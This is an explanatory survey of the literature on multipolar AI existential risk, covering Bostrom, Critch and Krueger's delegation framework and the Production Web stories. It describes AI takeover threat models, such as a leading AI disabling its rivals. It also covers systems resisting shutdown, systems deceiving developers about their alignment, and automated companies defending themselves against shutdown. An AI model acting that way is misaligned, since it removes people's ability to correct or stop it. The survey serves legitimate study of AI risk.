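# Many Advanced AI Systems at Once: Alignment and Coordination in the Literature on Existential Risk

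## One dominant AI system or many

A multipolar AI scenario is a future in which several powerful AI systems, or several actors that have them, coexist and none dominates the others. In a unipolar scenario, one system or actor dominates the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized both ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014), which is mostly about a single machine taking over but has one chapter on multipolar scenarios.

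Researchers who expect there to be many advanced AI systems disagree about what would make such a world deadly. Some worry mainly that AI systems will not do what their users want. Others worry that users and systems will fail to coordinate even if every system does what its user wants. Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, opened this dispute in 2021, and the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* and its critics took it up again in 2025.

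### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including its control over its own future. A world where people live in comfort but can never again decide anything important would count as such a loss. Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which are abrupt and typically involve an open takeover by a very advanced AI system, from accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions build up and feed into each other until society can no longer recover. Many multipolar scenarios are accumulative, though some unfold very quickly.

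Alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its stakeholder, the person or institution it acts for, wants. A well-aligned system can still do great harm to everyone else if that is what its stakeholder wants.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of people in practically every field. A fast takeoff might last days or months and a slow one many years, though writers draw the line in different places. A fast takeoff could leave the leading project far ahead of the next one, perhaps with a decisive strategic advantage, which is a superiority great enough for complete world domination. According to the EA Forum's online glossary entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the circumstances, so one that could have conquered the world of the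 year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination can also be much harder than destruction, since an AI system might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to rule what is left, or even to survive.

In a coordination problem, each party does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off than under an agreement they could have made. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between building AI carefully and building it fast. In each cell below, the first number is how well A does and the second is how well B does. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

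| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by rushing to win the market. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing too. So A does better by rushing, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Neither developer has misunderstood the situation, and a more obedient AI system would not help them, because the problem lies in the choice they face.

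An agreement that both developers could enforce would solve the problem, and a change in the payoffs might too. If developers came to believe that a rushed system would probably hurt its own maker, the payoff for rushing against a careful rival might fall from 4 to 2, and neither would have a reason to rush while the other was careful. Each would still rush if it expected the other to, but if each trusted the other to be careful, both would stay careful without the threat of punishment.

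### Bostrom on singletons, and on a world without one

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

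Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad. He allowed that one might contain a huge variety of agents pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. He also thought that a singleton could form without conquest or a founding act, if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same values, or if a moral code spread that told its followers to favour one another and so made joining worthwhile. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, so some writers see one as a remedy for the dangers of having many advanced AI systems at once.

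Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, though he called the question open. His main evidence was a historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This is rather weak evidence, since international bodies, the most recent step, have left states in charge. He also expected better surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to form, and widespread encryption to make some kinds harder.

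In the chapter on multipolar scenarios in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers what happens if no singleton forms at first. He assumes that machines can replace human workers cheaply and arrive quickly, that governments regulate little and that property rights hold. Under these assumptions, wages fall first. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, explains why in *Superintelligence 17*. Machines have so far mostly complemented human labour, making workers more productive and raising their pay. But once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to see why anyone would pay the person more than the machine costs to run, which may be less than a person needs to live on. Bostrom compares workers to horses, which carriages and ploughs made more useful until cars and tractors replaced them.

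All income would then go to capital, which includes the AI systems themselves. Total income would be enormous. People who own some capital would become very rich, and everyone else would depend on charity or redistribution.

A less familiar problem is population growth. Human populations grow over decades, but software can copy itself almost at once. If every new digital mind is entitled to a share of a common pool of resources, the minds most inclined to copy themselves will come to make up most of the population, which will grow until there is barely enough for each. Bostrom thinks selection would eventually push any population this way and that AI only speeds it up. He says one way to avoid this is to make each parent provide for its offspring from its own resources.

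Life for the digital workers could be grim. According to Grace's summary of the next part of the chapter in *Superintelligence 18*, employers would often find it convenient to copy a worker for a single job and switch the copy off afterwards, and they might select for minds that like living this way. In the long run the most efficient workers might not be conscious, leaving an advanced civilisation with nobody in it to benefit. Biological humans might survive without working, living on small savings and surrounded by medicine and technology they could not afford.

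Not everyone is convinced. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Grace quotes, expects smart machines always to complement somebody. He thinks people who work well with them will be very rich and will pay others for personal services. Grace doubts that this will hold once machines can do every job, but she also doubts that humans would end up destitute. She argues that people who own some capital should do well unless others take it from them or their own population grows very fast. If she is right, the poverty in Bostrom's scenario depends more on who owns the machines and whether anyone limits copying than on what the machines can do. That poverty could arise without any system disobeying its owner or anyone starting a war.

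A multipolar world would not necessarily be permanent. Bostrom considers whether a singleton might form later, either by treaty or through a second technological transition that gives one party a decisive lead. The book's emphasis on a single machine was never a consensus view. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that a world with many AI systems is more likely.

### What "multipolar" counts

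The AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* entry gives the usual definition of a multipolar scenario, one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The definition doesn't specify whether "multipolar" refers to the number of actors in control, the number of AI systems running, or the number of distinct goals those systems pursue, and these numbers can differ.

If one company ran a million copies of one model and no other company or state could resist it, this would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because one actor would be in control, even though there would be a million systems. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect such numbers because software is easy to duplicate and a developer can spread the huge cost of training over millions of copies. They conclude that systems of many agents are central to transformative AI, whoever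 owns them.

The number of goals among copies of a model depends on what training has produced. If every copy's goal is for the company to prosper, they share one goal, but if each copy's goal is to finish its own task, there may be a million. Two copies given opposing clients could work against each other as hard as two unrelated models would. Even if their goals differ, the copies are likely to share the same flaws and fail in the same circumstances because they run the same software.

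The opposite case is Bostrom's world of converging values, in which many actors and systems share one set of goals. He counts that as a singleton too, although no one is in command.

Even when writers agree on what they are counting, the number matters. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) starts from the contrast between one ruling AI and a fairly stable balance among many, but it also distinguishes an oligopoly of a few AIs from a world in which power is fully diluted. Three systems might strike a deal that three million could not, or might find it easier to combine against everyone else.

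Critch counts powers. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) he calls a scenario unipolar if it has one AI-enabled superpower and multipolar if it has several, and he sets this against the speed of takeoff:

| | One superpower | Several superpowers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | Left aside | A first batch of stories, in which automated companies gradually crowd people out |
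| Fast takeoff | Left aside | A second batch, in which events move quickly |

The table separates two questions that discussions of AI risk often conflate: how fast AI takes off and whether a single system comes to dominate. Many readers of *Superintelligence* remember a fast takeoff with a single winner, as if one implied the other. Critch wanted readners not to focus on speed, because he thought the process he feared, competition that continues regardless of which companies or systems take part, could happen at any pace.

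### What decides between one and many

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein call this the polarity problem. In a draft paper, they model it as a race between attack and defence. They assume that the first power-seeking AI to mature will want to disable any rival that could interfere with its plans, and that the rival will want to protect itself.

Three lengths of time then settle the matter. Attack time is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out its attack, defence time is how long the follower needs to secure itself, and lag is how far the follower's takeoff starts behind the leader's. If takeoff lasts equally long for both, the leader can strike at takeoff + attack time, and the follower is safe at lag + takeoff + defence time. Takeoff appears on both sides and cancels, so the outcome is unipolar exactly when

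attack time < lag + defence time.

The rule favours the attacker, since the follower has to make up its lag as well as prepare a defence. The two philosophers give an example in which the lag is probably months, attack and defence take days, and the chance of a single winner is 92 percent or more. With an average lag of 15, an average attack time of 30, a defence time of 3 and modest uncertainty about each, the chance drops to about 0.3 percent. Nobody knows the true values, so these figures are illustrations of the model, not predictions.

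Work on computer security suggests that the balance between attack and defence may depend on the resources each side has. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, and the attack succeeds. If the defender has the resources to find and repair nearly all of them, the defender may have the advantage. The lag between one project and the next depends partly on the number of projects, because the gaps are smaller when there are more competitors.

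Oddly, takeoff time makes no difference in the simple model. An AI safety textbook, in *What is an AI singleton?*, lists a fast takeoff among the things that make a single winner more likely, along with a monopoly over development and incentives to capture power. Bostrom thought the shape of takeoff mattered as well. If a takeoff lasts one year, with nine months of slow progress up to a crossover point and three months of rapid progress after it, a project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence at month twelve, while its rival reaches the crossover only at month fifteen. This gap does not matter in the simple model, because a finished defence works however much stronger the attacker has become. That is a strong assumption about a contest between a superintelligence and something far weaker, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves leave open whether relative capability should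 count.

In later versions of the models, each AI weighs its chances before attacking. An AI that could attack may hold back if it would lose trade or face retaliation after failing, or if it does not know whether it is the leader. Having more rivals also makes an attack less attractive, because the attacker has to divide its resources and beat all of them to become the only system left. The models leave out bargaining. If the systems could make deals and keep them, a world with many AI systems would be more likely.

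In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models, from developers such as Moonshot, are some months behind. The frontier is multipolar if we count actors. But the gaps are about as long as the one that decides the outcome in Bostrom's example, so a fast takeoff could change that count.

### How the dangers differ from a single takeover

If one AI system is dominant, the outcome depends almost entirely on what that system is trying to do, but if there are many, it also depends on how they interact. Hammond and colleagues give three reasons why making each system safe on its own is not enough. Systems aligned with different people can still fight if those people's interests clash. Errors that are tolerable in one system can compound across a network. And a group can acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has.

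They sort the resulting failures by what the agents want and what people want from them. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, as when two self-driving cars follow incompatible conventions at a junction. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for instance between pricing agents that are supposed to compete. Seven risk factors can bring such failures about:

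- information asymmetries: agents hold private information, which allows deception and spoils deals;
- network effects: a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures: training and competition favour agents with undesirable traits;
- destabilising dynamics: agents keep adapting to one another, and feedback loops follow;
- commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, so they miss out on mutual gains;
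- emergent agency: harmless parts combine into a whole with new goals or capabilities;
- multi-agent security: groups of agents open up new kinds of attack and new weak points.

The factors overlap, and most of them also affect firms and governments. The taxonomy describes how things go wrong, but it covers harms of every size, from a rigged market to a war, and gives little idea of which failures could be existential.

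In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith observes that many misaligned systems competing with one another can disempower humanity as surely as one can. They do not need to conspire. If AI systems that do not care about people hold all the power, how they divide it matters little to people. Having many systems protects humanity only if some of them are on its side, or if people keep enough power of their own to bargain with.

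### How researchers have rated the scenarios

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to say how likely it was that each of five scenarios had caused it. They published the results in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

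Only one of the five scenarios was plainly unipolar. In it, a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of world domination. Two others came from *What Failure Looks Like*, an earlier essay by Christiano. In one, AI systems pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. In the other, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and the systems eventually push people aside altogether. The last two scenarios were a war between humans that AI makes worse and deliberate misuse of AI.

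The median probabilities for the five scenarios all fell between 10 and 12.5 percent, but individual answers varied widely. A quarter of respondents gave the single takeover 5 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Every scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70 percent or higher. Respondents had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Still, 69 percent said they had lowered their estimate for the single takeover since entering the field. Some of them may have done so because they came to expect a different catastrophe first.

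The survey is now dated, and it had acknowledged flaws, including overlapping scenarios and a definition of catastrophe that left at least one respondent unsure what to include. It also had no option for a world in which obedient systems compete until people lose control. Critch published his stories of that kind the following year. Respondents who already had such a future in mind would probably have chosen "other scenarios", which had the highest median, at 20 percent.

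AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed a large sample of machine learning researchers about the overall risk of extinction from human-level AI. The median respondent appeared to put it at 5 to 10 percent. The figure does not show whether respondents had one system or many in mind.

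## Four kinds of delegation between people and AI systems

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) counted the people AI systems work for as well as the systems themselves. Counting only the systems, or the powers that control them, leaves those people out. Critch was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and David Krueger was a machine learning researcher in Montreal. They wrote for AI researchers who wanted to know how technical work might help prevent human extinction. Critch relied on many of the paper's terms in his later dispute with Christiano.

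### People, systems and three human abilities

Delegation here means that people hand AI systems responsibility for something they want done. The four kinds are named by the number of people, followed by the number of AI systems.

| Kind | Who delegates to what | A present-day example |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One stakeholder to one AI system | A programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug |
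| Single/multi | One stakeholder to several AI systems | A retailer runs a fleet of robots in its warehouse |
| Multi/single | Several stakeholders to one AI system | Colleagues share one AI assistant in a group chat |
| Multi/multi | Several stakeholders to several AI systems | Rival firms' trading algorithms deal on the same stock exchange |

Critch and Krueger think delegation goes well only if people keep three abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do, instruction is telling it what to do, and control is keeping or regaining charge of the situation when the other two fail, for instance by switching the system off. They compare this to a chief executive, Alice, delegating to her employee Bob. Alice needs some idea of what Bob can do before she gives him a job, and she has to explain the job in a way he understands. If he starts to behave erratically,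 she also needs to be able to cancel his building pass or fire him.

All three get harder as the number of people or AI systems grows. Members of a committee that oversees an AI system will hesitate to suggest shutting it down if the system might find out and make shutdown more difficult. With several systems, shutting down any one may be safe even if shutting them all down at once is not, just as a hospital can spare one doctor for a day but not all of them.

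Critch and Krueger preferred to speak of delegation because the more common word, alignment, becomes unclear when there are many people or systems. Its meaning is fairly clear for one system and one person, but much less clear for one system and several people who disagree. If there are several systems, "aligned" could mean that each serves its own stakeholder well, or that their combined effect is good. The trading algorithms in the table might be aligned in the first sense but not the second.

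### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to. Humanity's transformation of the Earth includes the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch gave an example that meets only the first condition. An AI salesman goes door to door selling solar panels so cheaply that the world gives up fossil fuels. This would change geopolitics, but people could end it by not answering the door.

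Critch and Krueger thought superintelligence was too strict a criterion. A superintelligence outdoes people in practically every field, but one strong ability might be enough to make an AI system unstoppable. They suggested three candidates: doing science and engineering better than all human experts together, copying itself faster than people can respond, and manipulating nations into giving up their resources. Similarly, a virus can kill a large animal without being cleverer than it in any ordinary sense, because it only has to get past the immune system.

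They also wanted to assume less about how AI works. Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seem to require something like a rational agent with goals. Prepotence is defined by effects, so a group of AI systems with no common goal can also be prepotent. Critch also told the Future of Life Institute that he did not want people to wait for superintelligence before dealing with existential risk.

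Prepotent AI could in principle be good for people, but Critch and Krueger expect that most unstoppable changes to the Earth would eventually kill everyone unless somebody took great care to prevent it. Humans need particular air, water, temperatures and food, while machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would probably be uninhabitable. The comparison is a bit unfair because engineers do not pick their designs at random, and Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety.

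Under the second condition, a technology is not prepotent if people could stop it by agreeing to, even if they never do and the outcome is terrible. Critch and Krueger noticed that humanity might have the power to prevent its extinction at every step and still fail to use it. They said this could be very important but set it aside, which is a large omission from a framework meant to draw attention to coordination.

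### How one person's system becomes many people's systems

Most early technical research on catastrophic risks from AI dealt with single/single delegation. Critch and Krueger agree that it comes first, since people who cannot get one system to serve one person will probably fail at anything harder. But they expect the simple case to be short-lived. According to their multiplicity thesis, soon after someone learns to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, other people will have incentives to get a share of control over it, and its creators or other institutions will have incentives to replicate it.

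They describe four pathways. Suppose the engineers at a steelworks build an AI system that buys the plant's electricity, and it works extremely well.

1. Outsiders want a share of control. The system's purchases have started to move prices across the region, so the grid operator demands the power to overrule it, and an investor offers to buy half of it.
2. The creators fall out. They never settled what to do if the experiment succeeded, and now some want low bills while others want to speculate on the electricity market.
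3. The creators sell copies. Forty other factories buy one.
4. Other groups replicate it. A software company and a university laboratory see what is possible and build their own versions.

The first two pathways turn single/single delegation into multi/single, and the other two then lead to multi/multi. Even if every system still does exactly what its owner wants, together they could bring down the grid if they all wait for the electricity price to fall on a cold evening and then buy at once. The original engineers could not have seen this in tests because they had only one system.

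The thesis is about incentives, which can fail to produce the result. A developer might keep its system secret, or takeoff might be so fast that nobody else has time to catch up. Some people treat the thesis as a reason to make the first system powerful enough to prevent all others. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that this is logically valid but politically and socially crazy, because it would alienate anyone whose help is needed. So far, the spread of advanced AI among several leading companies fits the thesis well.

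Small risks also matter more when they are repeated many times. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) imagined a million operations, such as a person handing a task to an AI system or one system upgrading another. To be even 55 percent sure that none of them causes a catastrophe, we would need to be about 99.99994 percent sure of each one, since 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If copies of one system carry out all the operations, the operations may be safe or unsafe together, so a good test of one copy would also be evidence about the others, and a missed flaw would do more damage.

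### Whether single/single methods are enough

Even if the multiplicity thesis is right, people may not need special methods for multi/multi delegation, because they might work out how to live with many powerful systems once they have them. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic and a pessimistic view of this.

The optimistic view is that people and institutions will coordinate by non-technical means, as they have before. In 1987, only fourteen years after scientists discovered damage to the ozone layer, countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals responsible. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy, has created and governed the internet's protocols by "rough consensus and running code".

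On the pessimistic view, people will struggle unless researchers prepare technical solutions in advance. Critch and Krueger's examples are the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms made the stock market fall suddenly, and the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind weapons such as the machine gun and mustard gas. They also ask readers to imagine that in ten years half of humanity can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up enormously, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power.

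None of these cases is very close to advanced AI. Fourteen years was quick for a treaty but could be far too slow for a technology that changes within months. Everyone survived the flash crash and could work out what had gone wrong, but we could not learn from a mistake that killed us all. The First World War is perhaps the most useful comparison, because the machine guns mostly did what the soldiers firing them wanted, so better guns would not have helped.

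Critch and Krueger do not say which view is right. Their own precautionary position is a value judgement that it is wise to solve the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. This is hard to disagree with as long as the work takes few resources, but it does not settle how much of it researchers should do in place of single/single work.

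One argument in the literature is that a discovery can help research and still do harm when companies use it. Suppose someone makes a breakthrough in single/single delegation while multi/multi delegation remains poorly understood. Other researchers can build on the breakthrough, but companies can also use it immediately to release systems for many different customers, without anyone having designed those systems to deal with one another.

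### Risk type 1a: a dangerous system that no team built

Critch and Krueger classify the ways a prepotent and unsurvivable AI technology might arise by the role of its developers. In types 1b to 1e, a team fails to see that its technology is prepotent (1b) or misaligned (1c), the technology gets out against the team's wishes (1d), or the team releases it on purpose (1e). Type 1a covers cases in which no single team was primarily responsible.

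In Critch and Krueger's example, Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages a service for developing machine learning software. The system lacks a key mental ability, so it is not prepotent. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Neither group built the resulting system alone, and neither tried to make it safe for humanity. Some people in both groups might have seen the danger and carried on, because it was in each group's interest to keep working on its product. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon, and warn that the world could accumulate "AI pollution" in the same way.

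The example does not separate coordination from alignment very well. Group A runs a system that can take in outside code and change itself, so we could reasonably blame Group A. If its system were well aligned and Group A did not want everyone to die, the system might have asked before using the algorithm, or not used it at all.

A second, better example of type 1a is a group of companies that run themselves. They might start in finance or manufacturing and spread to mining and oil, until together they could keep an economy going without people. Humans would then have nothing to trade and no way to influence that economy. Each company might have had a responsible founder, but nobody would have deployed the economy as a whole. Critch later developed a similar idea into a story called the Production Web.

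Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he thought the most likely risks were mostly of type 1a, though he did not know how to solve them. He compared them to a medical bill that arrives because nobody checked a patient's insurance, and said this kind of bureaucratic failure "is what is going to kill humanity". The patient, the doctor, the doctor's office and the insurer could each have caught the mistake, and none of them wanted it to happen.

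### The argument from neglect

Researchers who want to prevent extinction might do best to work where nobody is responsible, if most of the danger lies there. Critch argues for this mainly on economic grounds. A company cannot sell an AI system that does not do what its customers want, so industry will pay for single/single alignment whether or not anyone worries about extinction. He told the Future of Life Institute that the Netflix challenge, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, was already an alignment problem. He expected a second wave of commercial demand to pay for transparency, fairness and accountability within about ten years. He thought industry would also address some multi/multi problems, but only in ways that earn money. That would leave hard, unprofitable problems, such as getting AI systems from different countries to cooperate without a regulator that oversees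 them all.

In his post on research areas, Critch gave each of ten areas scores out of ten. Helpfulness is how much new contributions would help prevent an existential catastrophe. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks the world needs. The 2030 figures are his forecasts. "Zero" in the second column means that the simplest version of the work involves no people.

| Research area | Simplest setting | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 |
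|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability: holding people and companies responsible for what their systems do | Multi/multi | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability: making a system's reasoning understandable | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice: algorithms for group decisions | Multi/single | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness in machine learning | Multi/single | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 4 | 3 |
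| Avoiding side effects | Single/single | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations: the basic theory of agents and decisions | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning: training systems together by trial and error | Zero/multi | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning: inferring what people want | Single/single | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 3 | 1 |

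The scores depend on more than the number of people and systems. Multi-agent reinforcement learning scores poorly because Critch expects companies to use it to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, which might learn to cooperate with each other and leave people out. One person can use interpretability on one system, but it ties for first place because rival companies and nations may reach agreements more easily if they can see what each other's AI is doing.

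Critch thinks technical research helps mainly by preparing for what he calls governance demands, meaning social and political pressure on companies to make AI do or avoid certain things. A company will find it harder to dismiss a demand as impossible if the methods to meet it already exist. Koen Holtman, commenting on the post, doubted that regulators are waiting for research. Makers of medical equipment must already document every step of development and submit to audits before they can sell anything, and governments could impose the same rules on AI companies without any new technology.

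Critch gives preference learning 1 out of 10 for helpfulness and calls alignment research in general unhelpful for preventing extinction. Neglect alone cannot justify these judgments, since a well-funded field can still be very useful. They also need the claim that alignment research mostly brings forward the release of powerful systems, leaving less time for treaties. For example, if companies release a system as soon as it is 95 percent reliable, better research means they release it earlier, but it is no more reliable at release.

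In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano proposed a different model, in which companies weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed. Research that makes reliability easier to achieve would then make the released systems more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much to these decisions that he thinks treating it as the only factor is roughly right. Christiano's model seems more plausible for most products, since customers accept some errors in exchange for speed or a lower price. Christiano also pointed out that alignment has a direct benefit. If developers can control what their systems are trying to do, very capable systems are less likely to do things nobody wants.

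The claim that industry will solve alignment also has a weakness. Companies have good reason to fix failures that customers notice, but much less reason to look for ones that appear only in far more powerful systems. Critch and Krueger warn that methods that work on weaker systems could create a false sense of security, and that a system might deceive its developers about its alignment. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher who commented on the post, agreed that commercial incentives are strong, but still put the risk of existentially bad alignment failures at 10 percent if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing extra. He was also more optimistic than Critch about how well ordinary governance would cope.

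### What counts as one stakeholder, or one system

The argument from neglect depends on what counts as single/single delegation, and this is the framework's weakest point. Critch and Krueger count an institution as one stakeholder if it is organised and united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. They leave the question of when an institution meets that condition to future research.

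In a case Critch imagined, Microsoft pays OpenAI for a system that reads customers' emails and summarises what they want. If Microsoft is the only stakeholder, this is single/single delegation, and by Critch's argument the market will take care of it. If the customers are stakeholders too, the same software is multi/single delegation, and a summary that fits Microsoft's budget may not serve them well. Lucas Perry, who interviewed Critch for the Future of Life Institute, raised a similar worry when he said that a company's system for many people did not look single/single to him.

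One reasonable test for treating an institution as a single stakeholder is whether it has a way of reaching decisions that its members accept even when they lose. A company might pass this test on how to run its payroll but fail it on whether to release a system that could change the world. The second pathway of the multiplicity thesis describes such a split, where the creators come into conflict because the stakes have risen. So an institution is least likely to act as one stakeholder in the cases that matter most for existential risk. But firms and governments have long experience of turning many people's wishes into one decision, and Christiano noted in his comments on Critch's post that they could use single/single methods as individuals do.

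Counting AI systems is also hard. As a rough rule, Critch and Krueger count units as separate systems if each has fast connections between its own sensors, processors and actuators (the parts that act on the world) but only slow connections to the others. By this rule, a million identical copies on a million machines are a million systems. But a copy that knows it has copies might choose as if it were deciding for all of them, as a voter might reason that if she stays at home, others who think like her will too. The copies could then act together without communicating. Elsewhere, Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-makers, so a whole economy of machines can count as one prepotent system.

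It may be best to count AI systems separately for each of the three human abilities. For comprehension, the forty-one copies of the steelworks' electricity buyer are nearly one system, because an engineer who has studied one copy knows most things about the software, though not how the copies will affect each other. For instruction, they are forty-one systems, because each factory gives its copy different orders. For control, they are also forty-one, and switching them off one at a time might not be safe if the grid has come to depend on them.

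## The case that competition among many systems could end human control

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or system is the cause. He had argued the year before that researchers should study many people and many systems together, and these stories were his first concrete account of how neglecting this could kill everyone.

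Writers who share his view think people could also lose control through competition among AI systems, even if no system tries to take it. They do not deny that a single system could seize power.

### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is one that tends to play out no matter which agents carry out its steps. Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because, if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the people leading and the people following can swap places and the group will still get to the restaurant.

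If you want to keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade that person to leave the group. Critch suspects that some dangers from AI are similar. Aligning one system or shutting down one company would not stop the process, because others would carry on, and either step might even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete.

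Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explains it in terms of roles. A market has producers, consumers and regulators, no matter who fills those roles. Gilbert thinks the structure of the market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or regulators controlled by industry, explains more about a multipolar failure than the conduct of any particular firm.

Critch therefore sees preventing harmful RAAPs as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested parties produce a good result. He doesn't think all RAAPs are bad. For example, he endorsed Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for a market in which companies compete to supply solutions to AI risks as a process that could protect society.

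### The Production Web

In version 1a of the Production Web, Critch's main story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies use it to build management assistants. The software analyzes a company's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can manage their staff directly and even settle conflicts. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

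Companies that are mostly automated can make deals faster than others, and they begin to trade heavily among themselves. Some supply materials, buildings and electricity, and others have robots that can make almost anything. Together they form a web that can operate without input from outside companies. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

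At first people benefit from this, because goods and services are plentiful and very cheap. But banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to purely digital currencies and leave auditors without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Courts are little help, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, who are benefiting from low prices.

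By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing objectives incompatible with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer need to please anyone. Eventually they use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

Critch then changes the details:

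| Version | What happens differently | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Companies automate management first and engineering later, and they abandon banks | Struggle to keep track of the companies |
| 1b | Companies automate engineering first, and a coding assistant later leads to management software | The same as in 1a |
| 1c | Some banks automate themselves and keep the companies' business | Demand detailed reports, until countries with looser rules pull ahead |
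| 1d | Software organisations that broker deals start the process, and most of it takes little more than a year | React slowly, because the results look so good |

Version 1c covers regulation in the most detail. Governments notice the problem and respond sensibly, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. When some people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

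Version 1d is much faster and stranger. On day 1, a fictional company releases a digital currency and free bargaining software. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which find profitable deals between businesses and take a share of the proceeds. By day 150, the DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information in ways that make companies more willing to deal with the DAOs. One DAO gives away solar-powered houses, and by the end of the year it is building 100,000 a day. House prices fall, but few people complain because many homeowners receive free cars and yachts.

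In the scenario's second year, three decentralised autonomous organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories that each build about five more factories a day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would multiply into more than 60 million in ten days. Critch thinks such factories are more likely with many competitors than with one ruler, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

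In all four versions, automation increases, human control shrinks, and people die for lack of the same resources. This shared ending does not make that outcome likely, because Critch chose it and then wrote four routes to it. A reader who greatly admired the post still objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. But the versions make it easier to see how a good safeguard at one step, such as banks that keep up, could leave the overall direction unchanged.

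### Competition as a control loop

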